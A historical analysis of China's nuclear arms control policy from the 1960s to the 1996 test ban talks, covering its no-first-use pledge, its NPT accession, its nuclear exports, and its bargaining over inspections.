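China was unwilling to join disarmament negotiations. Non-aligned countries meeting in Cairo in October 1964 began a campaign for a world disarmament conference, largely to bring China into the negotiations. Washington told China in May 1966 that it would join a group to explore the idea. China refused to attend either the group or the conference, citing the war in Vietnam, and also ruled out joining the Geneva disarmament committee, which had not invited it. The New Zealand Press Association's *China Not Willing* reports that, according to American officials in November 1965, China had turned down several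 earlier requests. Each time, it had answered that the two countries must settle the question of Taiwan first.

China made one narrower offer to the United States, a mutual pledge of no first use. *U.S. Diplomacy Takes Wider View* (Reston, 1966) reported that Johnson first rejected it as propaganda to cover China's latest test. In May 1966 senators argued heatedly over whether the administration had dismissed the offer too quickly (Federation of American Scientists, 1966). Johnson then had his ambassador in Warsaw, John Gronouski, ask whether China would consider joining a test ban in connection with a no-first-use agreement.

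China answered in *People's Daily* in June. The newspaper treated the question as an American proposal and called it "a fraud" meant to draw China into the 1963 treaty, according to the Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966). The newspaper added that China would not join that treaty under any circumstances.

*People's Daily* was wrong to call this a proposal, since Washington had only asked a question. Johnson probably could not have delivered the American side of such a bargain. In July 1965 his arms control agency had drafted a much weaker promise, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries unless they joined a nuclear power in aggression, but it did not press the idea because the Joint Chiefs objected. China would also have given up a lot. Reston expected it to refuse because stopping its tests would freeze its program far below those of the other nuclear powers.

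### More tests, and the treaty of 1968

A freeze in 1966 would have made China give up much of the progress it made over the next few years. China exploded its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test. Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission had told congressional leaders in 1964 that a hydrogen bomb might take China four or five years if it had been fully cut off from Soviet knowledge, though less if it wanted a hydrogen explosion only for show. By the end of 1969 China had carried out ten tests, nine in the atmosphere.

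Zhou defended this testing in a public statement in 1966. He criticized the United States for rejecting the disarmament proposals, attacked both superpowers for negotiating on non-proliferation, and said that in these circumstances China had to test.

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, China refused to join. The freeze effect does not explain this refusal well, because China, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, would have faced no limit on its tests or arsenal. Its main new duty would have been not to pass nuclear weapons to others, a rule China itself had proposed for everyone in 1963.

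Politics better explains why China didn't sign. The United States and the Soviet Union had shaped the treaty in a committee where China had no seat, when China was hostile to both. Rusk had said in December 1963 that China accounted for 95 percent of America's interest in a non-proliferation agreement. China had also told non-nuclear countries that it built its bomb to break a monopoly. Signing would have meant accepting a privileged place in a treaty that barred those countries from building their own. A latecomer can evidently reject a rule that would barely limit its weapons if accepting it means endorsing the countries that wrote it.

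### Propaganda, preference or a bid for support

Much of China's disarmament plan looks like propaganda. Washington had already rejected the Asian zone in 1960, and China could be confident that the Americans would not abandon their bases around the world. Each refusal gave China another reason to keep testing. China also avoided the conference in 1966 where other countries could have asked how its proposals would work.

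China did, however, keep asking for a non-use agreement. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* notes that non-use also came first in a later Chinese plan, under which the superpowers would halve their arsenals. According to the Acronym Institute, when the United States proposed in the 1990s that the two countries agree not to aim missiles at each other, the Chinese foreign minister asked to add mutual no first use. This persistence makes sense for a weak nuclear state, because a non-use agreement, if everyone kept it, would have removed a threat that China could not match and left its large army untouched.

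China also sought support from non-nuclear countries. It wanted a summit of every government, where the nuclear powers would have been a small minority. The Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963) shows Zhou warning his visitors that the test ban would let the nuclear powers blackmail smaller countries. In *Politburo Talk by Zhou Enlai* (1965), he told the party leadership that the bomb had won China new admiration in the non-aligned world. He was speaking in private, so his remarks are good evidence of what the leaders valued.

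But not all the non-aligned countries accepted China's argument. African leaders had declared in July 1964 that they were willing to renounce nuclear weapons by agreement, and the Cairo meeting asked the nuclear powers not to spread them. Still, Rusk was disappointed by how little the world condemned the test.

These motives can coexist, but they do not explain every proposal equally well. China probably wanted a non-use agreement, which served its interests and which it kept requesting for decades. The evidence that it expected or even wanted the rest of the 1963 plan to be adopted is weak, especially for the complete test ban. China dropped that ban from its list of first steps once it could test.

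### Whether anyone can believe the pledge

No inspector can verify a promise of no first use, because it concerns what leaders will decide in a future war. Critics usually object that a government gives up nothing by making such a promise and can break it in minutes. That objection was strong in 1964, when China had tested a single device and could gain nothing by striking first, so its restraint proved little.

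Later evidence is more useful, because China could by then have built a different force. A country that plans to use nuclear weapons first has reason to keep some ready to fire, build short-range battlefield weapons, or acquire enough accurate missiles to destroy the enemy's. Lewis (2004) found in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* that China had about 80 operational warheads, all for land-based missiles. It kept the missiles off alert and the warheads in storage, and had no tactical nuclear weapons. Estimates of China's total stockpile were higher, but still much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

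In October 1964 a Pentagon office forecast that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans.

Lewis argues that this restraint was a choice, because China had long had the money and technology for a larger force and kept the same posture while the threats around it changed. He infers that its leaders believed a few warheads would deter a nuclear attack. They also seem to have feared losing control of weapons on alert more than losing weapons to a surprise attack. If so, the policy behind the pledge meant accepting a greater risk that an enemy could destroy China's small, off-alert force before it could retaliate.

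China's nuclear posture shows that it did not prepare for first use in the ways that the United States and the Soviet Union did. But soldiers can take warheads out of storage and mount them on missiles, and even a small force could fire first in desperation, so we cannot infer from the posture what a Chinese leader would do if the country were losing a war over Taiwan.

Chinese officials have raised that doubt themselves. In 2005 General Zhu Chenghu told reporters that China would use nuclear weapons if threatened in a conflict over Taiwan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China—No First Use*, the commander of China's nuclear missile forces later assured Donald Rumsfeld, the American defense secretary, that China would never strike first. In 2021 China reaffirmed the pledge after a former Chinese disarmament ambassador suggested rethinking it, according to Liu's *China backs 'no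 first use' nuclear policy*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry repeated the pledge in July 2024.

American criticism now focuses on the size of China's arsenal. Bonnie Jenkins, then the senior American arms control official, told a Senate committee that she questioned the sincerity of a Chinese proposal for a no-first-use treaty among the nuclear powers. According to Morning Star's *US dismisses Chinese proposal for no-first-use treaty between nuclear-armed states*, she doubted it because China had more than 500 warheads and might have 1,000 by 2030. The buildup weakens the case Lewis made in 2004, as do reported moves to keep some missiles on higher alert. But a country that fears a disarming attack may also want more warheads so that enough survive for retaliation, so the size of the arsenal alone is not enough to establish why China is expanding it.

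## From the United Nations seat to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1971 to 1992

Until 1971 China commented on nuclear diplomacy from outside the United Nations, where the government in Taiwan held China's seat. In October of that year the General Assembly gave the seat to Beijing, along with a permanent place and a veto on the Security Council. China took on the duties of the UN Charter, but none that restricted its nuclear weapons. Qiao Guanhua, its first speaker in the Assembly, told the superpowers that if they were keen on disarmament they should promise not to use nuclear weapons first. According to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, Qiao called this "not a difficult thing to do".

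### Joining the institutions

China's first treaty commitment on nuclear weapons covered only Latin America. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) recounts that China signed up in the early 1970s to the treaty that made the region a nuclear-free zone. China promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries in the zone, which its no-first-use pledge already ruled out.

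In 1978 China took part in the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. Delegates adopted a final document by consensus, but it only recommended goals. The records of the United Nations (1978) include an amendment demanding that the superpowers "take the lead in a speedy and massive reduction" of their arms and forces. The idea that the superpowers should make cuts first was therefore circulating four years before China specified how large those cuts should be.

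A more practical result of the session was a new disarmament body in Geneva. It replaced the committee that the United States and the Soviet Union had jointly chaired, which had negotiated the NPT without China. The new body had no permanent superpower chairmen and had room for all five nuclear powers. This suited Beijing, since the Chinese Foreign Ministry holds that a few big powers should not monopolize disarmament. China took its seat in 1980. The body, now called the Conference on Disarmament, works by consensus, so membership let China block agreements without obliging it to accept any.

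China had few people who could use this position. Its Foreign Ministry set up a small disarmament division only in 1982. That June, the CIA's *China at the UN* (1982) credited China with supporting various arms control resolutions in Geneva, but found no sign that China had well-developed ideas of its own about alternative strategies.

On 1 January 1984 China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Because China was already a nuclear-weapon state, it did not have to open any of its plants, military or civilian, to inspection. In 1985 it volunteered some of its civilian facilities. More important, Chinese officials promised on joining that buyers of China's nuclear exports would use them only for peaceful purposes, accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, and not resell them without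 China's consent.

In March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang announced that China would carry out no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where it had last tested in October 1980. The promise covered most of what the Partial Test Ban Treaty required, though China still did not sign it. By then China was testing underground and needed the treaty's exemption for underground tests, which it had attacked in 1963.

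China also joined the treaties that ban nuclear weapons in Antarctica, in outer space and on the seabed. According to Gill and Medeiros's *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, none of these treaties really limited China's arsenal or where it deployed its weapons.

### The offer of 1982

China made its most specific disarmament offer on 11 June 1982, when Foreign Minister Huang Hua spoke at the General Assembly's second special session on disarmament. The United Nations' *8th Plenary Meeting* (1982) records his proposal that the two superpowers stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and halve their stocks of every type of nuclear weapon and delivery system. After that, the other nuclear states would also stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, and would reduce their arsenals according to an agreed scale and procedure.

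Huang then said that if the superpowers took the lead in this way, China was ready to join "all other nuclear States" in ending the development and production of nuclear weapons and in reducing them until none were left. This is the origin of China's "deep cuts first" condition, that the United States and Russia greatly reduce their arsenals before China joins disarmament negotiations. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* calls the 1982 package China's first concrete proposal on nuclear disarmament. The 1963 plan was also fairly concrete, but it did not include a numerical target or a promise to act once others had met it.

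Besides making the 50 percent cut, the superpowers would have had to end their tests and stop improving their weapons, and Huang wanted conventional forces reduced at the same time. Because China offered to act together with all the other nuclear states, a refusal by Britain or France might have given it a reason to stay out. Huang named no figure for China's cut, and China could go on testing and building weapons until the superpowers had finished.

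Huang defended this order on grounds of fairness. In his view, only the superpowers could wage a nuclear war, so equal and simultaneous cuts would leave weaker states exposed. Other speakers that morning put the world's nuclear warheads at 40,000 to 50,000, of which China had at most a few hundred. Huang also described the freeze effect, saying that whichever superpower was ahead would want to "freeze the status quo" to keep its lead, and that its rival would try to catch up. He was talking about the Americans and the Soviets, who were arguing over whether a freeze or reductions should come first, but his reasoning fits China's position at least as well.

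Three days earlier, the CIA had told American officials that staying out of arms talks served China well, because it could criticize the superpowers' arsenals while developing its own. The agency also thought China did not want the superpowers to reach an agreement. Beijing feared a deal that would leave more Soviet weapons facing China, and it relied on American hostility to Moscow for its security. The Soviets argued that nuclear limits should also cover China, Britain and France.

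If the CIA was right, China had set a condition that it neither expected nor wanted the superpowers to meet soon. But the agency was inferring motives, and it wrote before Huang made the offer. His speech did publicly commit China to a specific step if others took specific steps first.

### From half to "drastic"

A 50 percent cut became more likely in November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms. Their negotiators began working toward a treaty on long-range weapons. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles, including Soviet ones in Asia that could reach China.

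In 1988 China changed its condition from a cut by half to "drastic reductions," according to *China, Nuclear Weapons, and Arms Control* (Manning, Montaperto and Roberts, 2000). By 1995 China also wanted the United States and Russia to adopt no first use, reduce their long-range forces far below the levels of their latest treaty, and give up short-range nuclear weapons and research on missile defense. It wanted the United States to keep its nuclear weapons at home and off alert.

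Chinese officials also hinted that China could not negotiate while its weapons were technically inferior. Manning and colleagues report that some Chinese specialists praised improvements to China's arsenal as a step toward arms control, because they would allow China to take part sooner as something like an equal.

The timing supports the charge that China made its conditions for joining arms talks harder to meet. In 1988 the superpowers had not yet met the old condition, and the official American stockpile, at about 23,000 warheads, was slightly larger than in 1982. China dropped the 50 percent figure when a cut of that size began to look likely, but before anyone had made one. By 1996 the American stockpile had fallen to less than half its 1982 size, and both Washington and Moscow had stopped testing. They were still improving their weapons, so they had not met every term of the 1982 offer.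 But if China had kept its original terms, it would have found it much harder to explain its absence from the talks.

China's reply is that the remaining gap was vast. Chinese diplomats argued at the United Nations that the superpowers could halve their arsenals and still destroy the world several times over. Even in the mid-1990s, after the largest cuts in history, the American stockpile was dozens of times the size of China's. The later wording also had some precedent. Elsewhere in the 1982 speech, Huang had said, without giving a figure, that other states should join after the superpowers had "substantially cut back their armaments".

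The reply justifies China's reluctance to negotiate but does not explain why the condition changed. When China chose the 50 percent figure in 1982, anyone could calculate how many weapons such a cut would leave. Most likely, Beijing never meant to bargain over its arsenal while it was so far behind, and had picked a cut that seemed very unlikely to happen. The new wording also left Beijing alone to decide when reductions were drastic enough, whereas other governments could have shown that they had halved their arsenals.

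### Why China joined the NPT

China acceded to the NPT in March 1992, after refusing to sign it in 1968. The treaty recognized China's arsenal but did not limit its size, so China could build more warheads and continue testing. China agreed not to spread nuclear weapons, to pursue disarmament talks, and to require safeguards on its nuclear exports to non-nuclear states.

These terms had not changed since 1968. Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials, writes that by the mid-1980s some of them had noticed that China was opposing on principle a treaty that would require it to give up nothing. China had already made similar promises about exports. The obstacle was political. In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping was consolidating power and pushing through disputed economic reforms, and signing would have broken openly with Mao Zedong's foreign policy and with China's claim to speak for the Third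 World. In January 1984 Zhao Ziyang declared at the White House that China did not encourage proliferation or help other countries build nuclear weapons, but his government continued to call the treaty discriminatory.

That complaint grew harder to sustain as more developing countries joined, among them Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia, because China could hardly defend them against a treaty they had chosen. China had also long argued that the superpowers must deal with their own arsenals before anyone else's, but the superpowers' agreements of the late 1980s weakened this objection. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros, 2001) concludes that these agreements mattered especially to the Chinese military, and that they and the treaty's wider membership were necessary for China's accession and possibly sufficient.

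American and Soviet progress toward large cuts led China to make its condition for reducing its own arsenal harder to meet, but also made China more willing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required no reductions.

China also had something to gain from the NPT. Some Chinese writers argued that it would help stop Japan or Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, and Medeiros cites a June 1988 article on this point. In 1990 Colonel Zou Yunhua, an arms control specialist in the Chinese military, wrote that the treaty had defects but had helped hold back countries close to having a bomb. China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors, and it expected NPT membership to help revive a 1985 nuclear trade agreement with the United States. Congress had attached conditions that kept the agreement from taking effect.

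In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and Western governments and Japan responded with sanctions. China then looked for ways to restore its standing, which Medeiros regards as the immediate reason senior leaders supported joining the NPT. In August 1990 China sent observers to the conference that reviews the treaty every five years. In August 1991, during a visit by Japanese Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu, it announced that it would join.

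China timed the announcement well. Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit China since the Tiananmen killings, and he had come partly to press for more Chinese action against proliferation. Japan had been providing about 70 percent of China's development aid and had suspended much of it in 1989. After the announcement, Kaifu agreed to $1.5 million in emergency flood relief, and the two governments discussed $6 billion for economic and agricultural projects.

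France had announced in June 1991, without telling Beijing beforehand, that it would join the treaty, which would leave China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside it. That same month, Chinese officials told Reginald Bartholomew, a senior American arms control official, that China was "seriously considering" signing. Medeiros argues that the French decision affected only the timing of China's decision, because the debate in Beijing had begun in late 1987 or early 1988.

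The officials he interviewed had reason to prefer an account in which China decided for itself. But the evidence of the 1988 article and the 1990 observers does not depend on their memories, and both came before the French announcement. The article also came before Tiananmen, so isolation cannot have started the debate, but it may well have led to the decision, since several years of discussion had produced none until China needed better relations abroad.

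American pressure seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Washington had urged China to sign the NPT since the nuclear trade talks of the early 1980s, and by 1991 Congress was threatening China's normal trade status. Medeiros mainly argues that American policy did a great deal to change Chinese behavior, yet he lists NPT membership among the steps it did not influence. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that the hope of American reactors won over the nuclear industry. Perhaps the prospect of trade built support within China, while American demands had little effect on the decision to join.

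### What China sold

China's leaders had once defended the spread of the bomb to socialist countries, but they were more reluctant to help any country build one. Foreign Minister Chen Yi said in 1965 that it was "unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs", and China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya. Pakistan was the main exception. The table lists the main nuclear exports that Medeiros describes.

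| Buyer | Main supplies | Period | Under safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Probably a bomb design and highly enriched uranium; help for plants making bomb material | Early 1980s to mid-1990s | No |
| Argentina | Uranium, some of it enriched to 20 percent, and heavy water | Early 1980s | No |
| Brazil | About 200 kg of low-enriched uranium | Early 1980s | No |
| South Africa | Low-enriched uranium and 60 tons of heavy water | Early 1980s | No |
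| India | 130 to 250 tons of heavy water | 1982 to 1987 | No |
| Algeria | A research reactor | Agreed in 1983 | Algeria accepted them in 1991 |
| Iran | Small research reactors, training and laboratory equipment | From 1985 | Yes |

China probably began cooperating with Pakistan on nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s, after India's first nuclear test. By 1983 the US State Department had concluded that China was helping Pakistan's weapons program, possibly including the design of the device. China wanted a strong ally on India's other border. Its scientists also learned from Pakistan's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, which were built from stolen European designs and were more advanced than China's own equipment.

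China also sold India heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The shipments probably went to reactors that made plutonium for India's weapons program. China's motive for these sales was money rather than strategy. The Chinese government had told its nuclear industry to turn from mostly military to mostly civilian work, and the industry needed foreign currency. Individual companies negotiated their own contracts, often through middlemen, and the Foreign Ministry had no formal say.

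China first made promises about such sales in 1984. Until 1992 those promises were outside the NPT, and China's record of keeping them was poor. If the shipments to India continued until 1987, some of them broke the promise to require safeguards. Soon after Zhao's statement at the White House, American officials learned that Chinese scientists had visited Kahuta, the plant where Pakistan enriched uranium for weapons, which Beijing called an exchange of information.

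The Algerian reactor was a less clear case. In early 1991, American satellites found it in the desert, with no power lines and cooling towers that seemed too large for its declared size. China replied that it had signed the contract in February 1983, before it joined the IAEA, and so had no duty to require inspections. Algeria then agreed to them. Press reports later revealed that China had given an American ambassador a copy of the contract in 1988, but his office had not passed it on.

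### After accession

China kept helping Pakistan's nuclear program after joining the NPT. In 1995 a Chinese company sent a special industrial furnace to Khushab, where Pakistan was building a reactor to make plutonium outside safeguards. In November that year China published a white paper on arms control, reproduced by the Nautilus Institute (1995), with a chapter on "strict control over the transfer of sensitive materials". At about the same time, a subsidiary of the state nuclear corporation sold 5,000 specially made ring magnets to the laboratory at Kahuta for its centrifuges.

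The Foreign Ministry publicly denied the sale, but its officials said privately that they had not known about it and that no international control list named ring magnets. The argument about control lists relied on a narrow reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping non-nuclear states to acquire the bomb. The magnets were made for machines that enriched uranium for Pakistan's weapons. American law could have forced Washington to cancel $10 billion in loan guarantees for companies doing business in China. The Clinton administration found no evidence that China's central government had knowingly approved the sale, and it imposed no sanctions after China promised on 11 May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards.

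The dispute over Iran was almost the reverse. China gave up nuclear deals that the NPT allowed in order to protect its relations with Washington. Iran belonged to the treaty and the deals were under safeguards, but the United States believed Iran was secretly seeking a bomb and wanted China to stop. In 1992 China dropped the sale of a 20-megawatt reactor just before Congress held a close vote on China's trade status. In 1995 it suspended the sale of two much larger power reactors, and in 1997 it agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran.

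By the early 2000s, according to Medeiros, China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. He credits much of this to American pressure and incentives, and thinks China would probably not have made the 1997 promise on Iran without them. Joining the NPT had required little of China and improved its standing, but restricting exports meant losing money and disappointing Pakistan and Iran, and China did it one dispute at a time.

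China changed less on missiles, which the NPT does not cover. In 1988, after selling medium-range DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia, China agreed not to export similar ones. In the early 1990s it promised to follow the original guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier countries, but did not join. In 2001 Medeiros reported that Chinese companies were still supplying technology and equipment to missile programs in Pakistan and Iran.

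## China's demands in the test ban negotiations of 1994 to 1996

In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva began negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions. China had never before taken part in an important disarmament negotiation from beginning to end, as Zou Yunhua notes in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998). Zou, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, served on the Chinese delegation as a negotiator and verification expert, according to the author note in *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (1999). The fullest account from outside the delegation is Rebecca Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009). Johnson, a former Greenpeace campaigner for a test ban, reported on the talks from Geneva and later interviewed China's ambassador, Sha Zukang.

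In June 1993, China's weapons scientists had described their worries about a test ban to visitors from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. According to NRDC's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, they thought a ban would freeze the huge American and Russian lead in weapons, and they cared more about no first use of nuclear weapons than about testing. They also wanted a few more tests and thought China might be able to stop testing by September 1996.

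### A draft full of brackets

The Conference's consensus rule let any of its 38 members (61 from June 1996) block a treaty. One working group dealt with verification and another with legal questions. Delegations put their proposals into a shared draft, with square brackets around disputed words. By September 1994 the draft had 95 pages and over a thousand pairs of brackets. Many concerned punctuation or phrasing, but according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), which Johnson wrote during the talks, a few marked serious political disputes. At the end of 1995 the draft had more than 1,200 pairs.

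This method let a delegation easily keep a demand in the draft by refusing to remove the brackets around it. On 28 May 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, presented a draft without brackets. A government that disliked his text now had to object openly and risk being blamed for wrecking the treaty. By then the five nuclear powers were settling many of the hardest questions among themselves, in weekly meetings that the Acronym Institute describes as increasingly prominent.

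### Peaceful explosions

China wanted the treaty to allow nuclear explosions for research and civilian purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried them for mining and large construction projects but gave them up because of contamination and cost. Sha argued that China, a populous developing country short of energy and minerals, could not renounce a technology that might be useful. Under his proposal, only the recognized nuclear powers could carry out such explosions, with international approval and monitoring.

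Nearly every other delegation objected, because a nuclear device for moving earth is essentially a bomb and weapon designers can learn from exploding it. India made China's position more awkward by proposing the same right for any state that had already carried out a peaceful explosion, as India said it had done in 1974. Most negotiators at first assumed the demand was a bargaining chip, but Johnson reports that they became less sure as Beijing kept putting effort and prestige into it.

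In February 1996 Iran proposed allowing a peaceful explosion if four-fifths of the treaty's members agreed. Several delegations liked the idea because they expected no request ever to pass. Campaigners then warned them that weapons laboratories could use the clause to justify new research, and the proposal lost support. Sha next said China would accept the general wording of the ban that most countries favored if the other nuclear powers accepted a separate article allowing peaceful explosions by consensus. Ramaker's May draft contained no such article.

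On 6 June Sha announced that China would "go along with a temporary ban" so that the talks could finish on time. In return China got a clause, worked out with Canada, in the treaty's article on reviews. The clause lets a member ask a review conference, held every ten years once the treaty is in force, to consider peaceful explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it recommends an amendment, which a single vote against can defeat at a second conference. China could claim to have kept the option open, although any one member can block it.

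China gained nothing else at that point. Three weeks later, Ramaker's revised draft still contained an inspection rule that Sha had said China would not accept.

### No first use and the smallest explosions

China also wanted the treaty's preamble to call for agreements on no first use and on never using nuclear weapons against countries without them. It proposed a separate article giving the treaty's members security assurances, or promises not to attack them with nuclear weapons. These requests continued the policy China had announced in 1964, but they also had a practical purpose. The scientists who met the NRDC group had linked a date for ending tests to a pledge of non-use or no first use by all the nuclear powers.

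The other four nuclear powers opposed the no-first-use paragraph. Many non-aligned countries supported security assurances in principle but would not press for them in a treaty about testing. According to the records of the Conference on Disarmament, John Holum, head of the American arms control agency, warned members against "overloading" the treaty with aims they could not yet achieve. In March 1996 Ramaker moved the proposed article on assurances to the end of his outline, in brackets. The final treaty contains neither the assurances nor a call for no first use. China had already softened its language on disarmament in September 1995, when it accepted the elimination of nuclear weapons as an ultimate goal and stopped insisting on their complete prohibition "at an early date".

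China had more success with the definition of a banned explosion. It proposed to ban any nuclear weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", however little. The other nuclear powers publicly supported a comprehensive ban while privately discussing how large a test to allow. According to the Acronym Institute, the United States wanted to permit yields equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Britain reportedly favored 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia at least 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons.

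The countries with less advanced equipment wanted higher limits because they needed larger explosions to learn anything. Very small tests are also hard to control. The Chinese scientists told the NRDC visitors that a test meant to stay below 10 kilograms can produce several dozen tons. A limit of a few kilograms would therefore have been most useful to the United States, a small example of the freeze effect. China was thought to want tests of up to several hundred tons, although its diplomats avoided giving a figure. If so, its public demand for zero was mainly a way to stop the others from agreeing on a very low limit.

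France and the United States accepted a ban on explosions of any size in August 1995. France was being heavily criticized for deciding to resume testing, and President Clinton's government had received expert advice that very small tests would do little to keep old weapons safe. In March 1996 China dropped its own wording and accepted an Australian text, because everyone now understood it to ban explosions of any size. China got the rule it had publicly asked for, but mostly because of decisions by France and the United States.

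### Who gets to watch

To detect secret tests, most delegations favored a worldwide network that would pick up tremors in the ground, sound waves in the ocean, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. China wanted to add internationally funded satellites and about 60 sensors for the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. It argued that these additions were essential for detecting tests in space or high in the atmosphere, and that they would make the sensors for low-frequency sound unnecessary.

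Only Pakistan supported the satellites. Other delegations considered them far too expensive, and some experts doubted that the pulse sensors could tell a bomb from lightning. China also opposed equipment to detect radioactive gases, which can leak from underground tests, arguing that it would add too little to justify its cost. China lost all these arguments. The final plan had 321 stations, including 60 for low-frequency sound and 40 equipped to detect the gases, but no satellites or pulse sensors.

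China's objection to "national technical means", the satellites and other instruments that a country uses to watch others, helps explain the satellite proposal. The United States wanted any member to be able to request an inspection based on information from these instruments, arguing that international inspectors had missed Iraq's nuclear program before 1991. Sha replied that nationally gathered evidence was "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and complained that false American intelligence had already been used against China. The Chinese scientists had gone further in 1993, saying that verification techniques not available to every party should be illegal.

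If the treaty organization had its own satellites, as China proposed, it would depend less on American ones, and China would see the same pictures as everyone else. According to the Acronym Institute, diplomats believed this was China's main reason for the proposal. They also saw a contradiction in China's position, since China feared unfounded inspections but extra evidence from national satellites could clear up a suspicious event without a site visit.

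In August 1995 France suggested a compromise that would make inspection requests harder to approve if they were based on national information rather than the international network. China rejected it, and the next month declared that it would not accept inspections triggered by national means or "any other information". But the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called the issue a treaty-breaker for his government too, and China eventually gave way. The treaty allows national information if a country collects it in line with generally recognized principles of international law, which negotiators understood to exclude espionage. Ramaker also stated for the record that verification would respect national sovereignty. According to *Article IV*, FAS's explanation of the treaty's verification rules, the final text recognizes national technical means as a way to check compliance.

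### Thirty votes out of 51

Once a member has asked for an inspection, the treaty's Executive Council decides whether it goes ahead. Under what negotiators called a "red light" procedure, the inspection would start automatically unless enough Council members voted to stop it. Under a "green light" procedure, it could start only if enough of them voted for it. The United States had suggested a red light for a quick first visit and a green light for anything more intrusive, such as drilling.

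China wanted every stage of the inspection process to require the council's approval. It proposed up to three days of compulsory consultation, then up to three weeks for consideration and preparation, and then a first inspection of no more than 15 days. A second inspection could last up to 30 days. Each inspection would need the support of two-thirds of the council, which is 34 of the 51 members in the final treaty. Russia and Israel also wanted a two-thirds vote, so China's position on the vote was not extreme. Israel, a close American ally with its own secret nuclear site, asked for ten days of consultation.

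Ramaker's draft of 28 May required a simple majority, or 26 votes, to approve an inspection. Ledogar's delegation was willing to accept this, but Sha refused. He pointed out that elsewhere the draft distinguished between procedural matters, which needed a simple majority, and matters of substance, and he argued that sending inspectors into a country could only be a matter of substance. In the conference of all members, for example, the treaty requires a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions if consensus fails (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

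Sha then proposed three-fifths, after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept it. The United States at first refused, and Ramaker kept the simple majority in his revised draft of 28 June. Sha said China would not sign on those terms. Washington had been telling other governments not to reopen the text, but it did not want to lose China's support so late. It agreed to "at least 30 affirmative votes", halfway between the 26 in Ramaker's draft and the 34 China had first wanted.

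China would normally have a council seat, because the rules reserve some seats for countries with important security interests and nuclear capabilities. The table shows how much help China would need from other members to block an inspection under each rule in a council of 51.

| Rule | Votes needed | Other members China needs to block an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic start unless three-quarters object (Iran's draft for a first visit) | 39 to stop it | 38 voting against |
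| Simple majority (Ramaker's drafts) | 26 to start it | 25 not voting for it |
| Final rule | 30 to start it | 21 not voting for it |
| Three-fifths (Sha's compromise) | 31 to start it | 20 not voting for it |
| Two-thirds (China's first position) | 34 to start it | 17 not voting for it |

Under a green light procedure, a member that abstains or stays away helps the suspected country as much as one that votes no. China would therefore only need cautious governments to avoid taking sides, rather than to oppose the United States publicly.

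If the United States asked to inspect Lop Nur and all 17 council members from North America and Europe voted in favor, it would still need nine more votes under a simple majority, 13 under the final rule and 17 under China's original proposal. Those votes would have to come from the other 34 seats, which belong to Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and the rest of Asia. Even the first 17 votes are a generous assumption, since Russia belongs to the Eastern European group.

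The number of countries that must approve an inspection matters most to a country that has weak satellites and sensors and expects to be inspected. It can rarely gather enough evidence to accuse a stronger country, so it gains little from easy inspections. It also cannot easily disprove an accusation based on another country's secret data. A high threshold forces the accuser to convince governments outside its own alliance, perhaps by showing them the evidence. Once China had accepted that the United States could use its satellites to request an inspection, it had more reason to care how many countries had to agree.

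But China gave up most of the delay it had wanted. China's own experts had pointed out that xenon-133, one of the gases that can reveal a nuclear test, is gone after two weeks, and China's proposed timetable could have kept inspectors away for longer than that. The final treaty requires inspectors to arrive within a week of the request, though a majority of the council can stop the inspection once they are there. Drilling requires a further vote. A country may shield secrets unrelated to testing, and the council can penalize frivolous or abusive requests.

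Other countries shared the fear that these safeguards addressed. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on chemical weapons. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle, American officials began to worry about their own secrets, and in 1991 Washington offered a much weaker system. China and several other countries cautiously approved. The United States and China both preferred more intrusive inspections when they expected others to be inspected. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski, 1998) describes how China, after signing the test ban, simulated an inspection with the United States, its former opponent.

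### A treaty that could not start without India

China wanted the treaty to take effect only after every country with significant nuclear technology had ratified it. Its early proposal required ratification by all members of the Conference on Disarmament and all countries known to have nuclear reactors. China made the list this long to include India, Israel and Pakistan, which could build nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. It especially did not want to give up testing while India, its rival, remained free to test.

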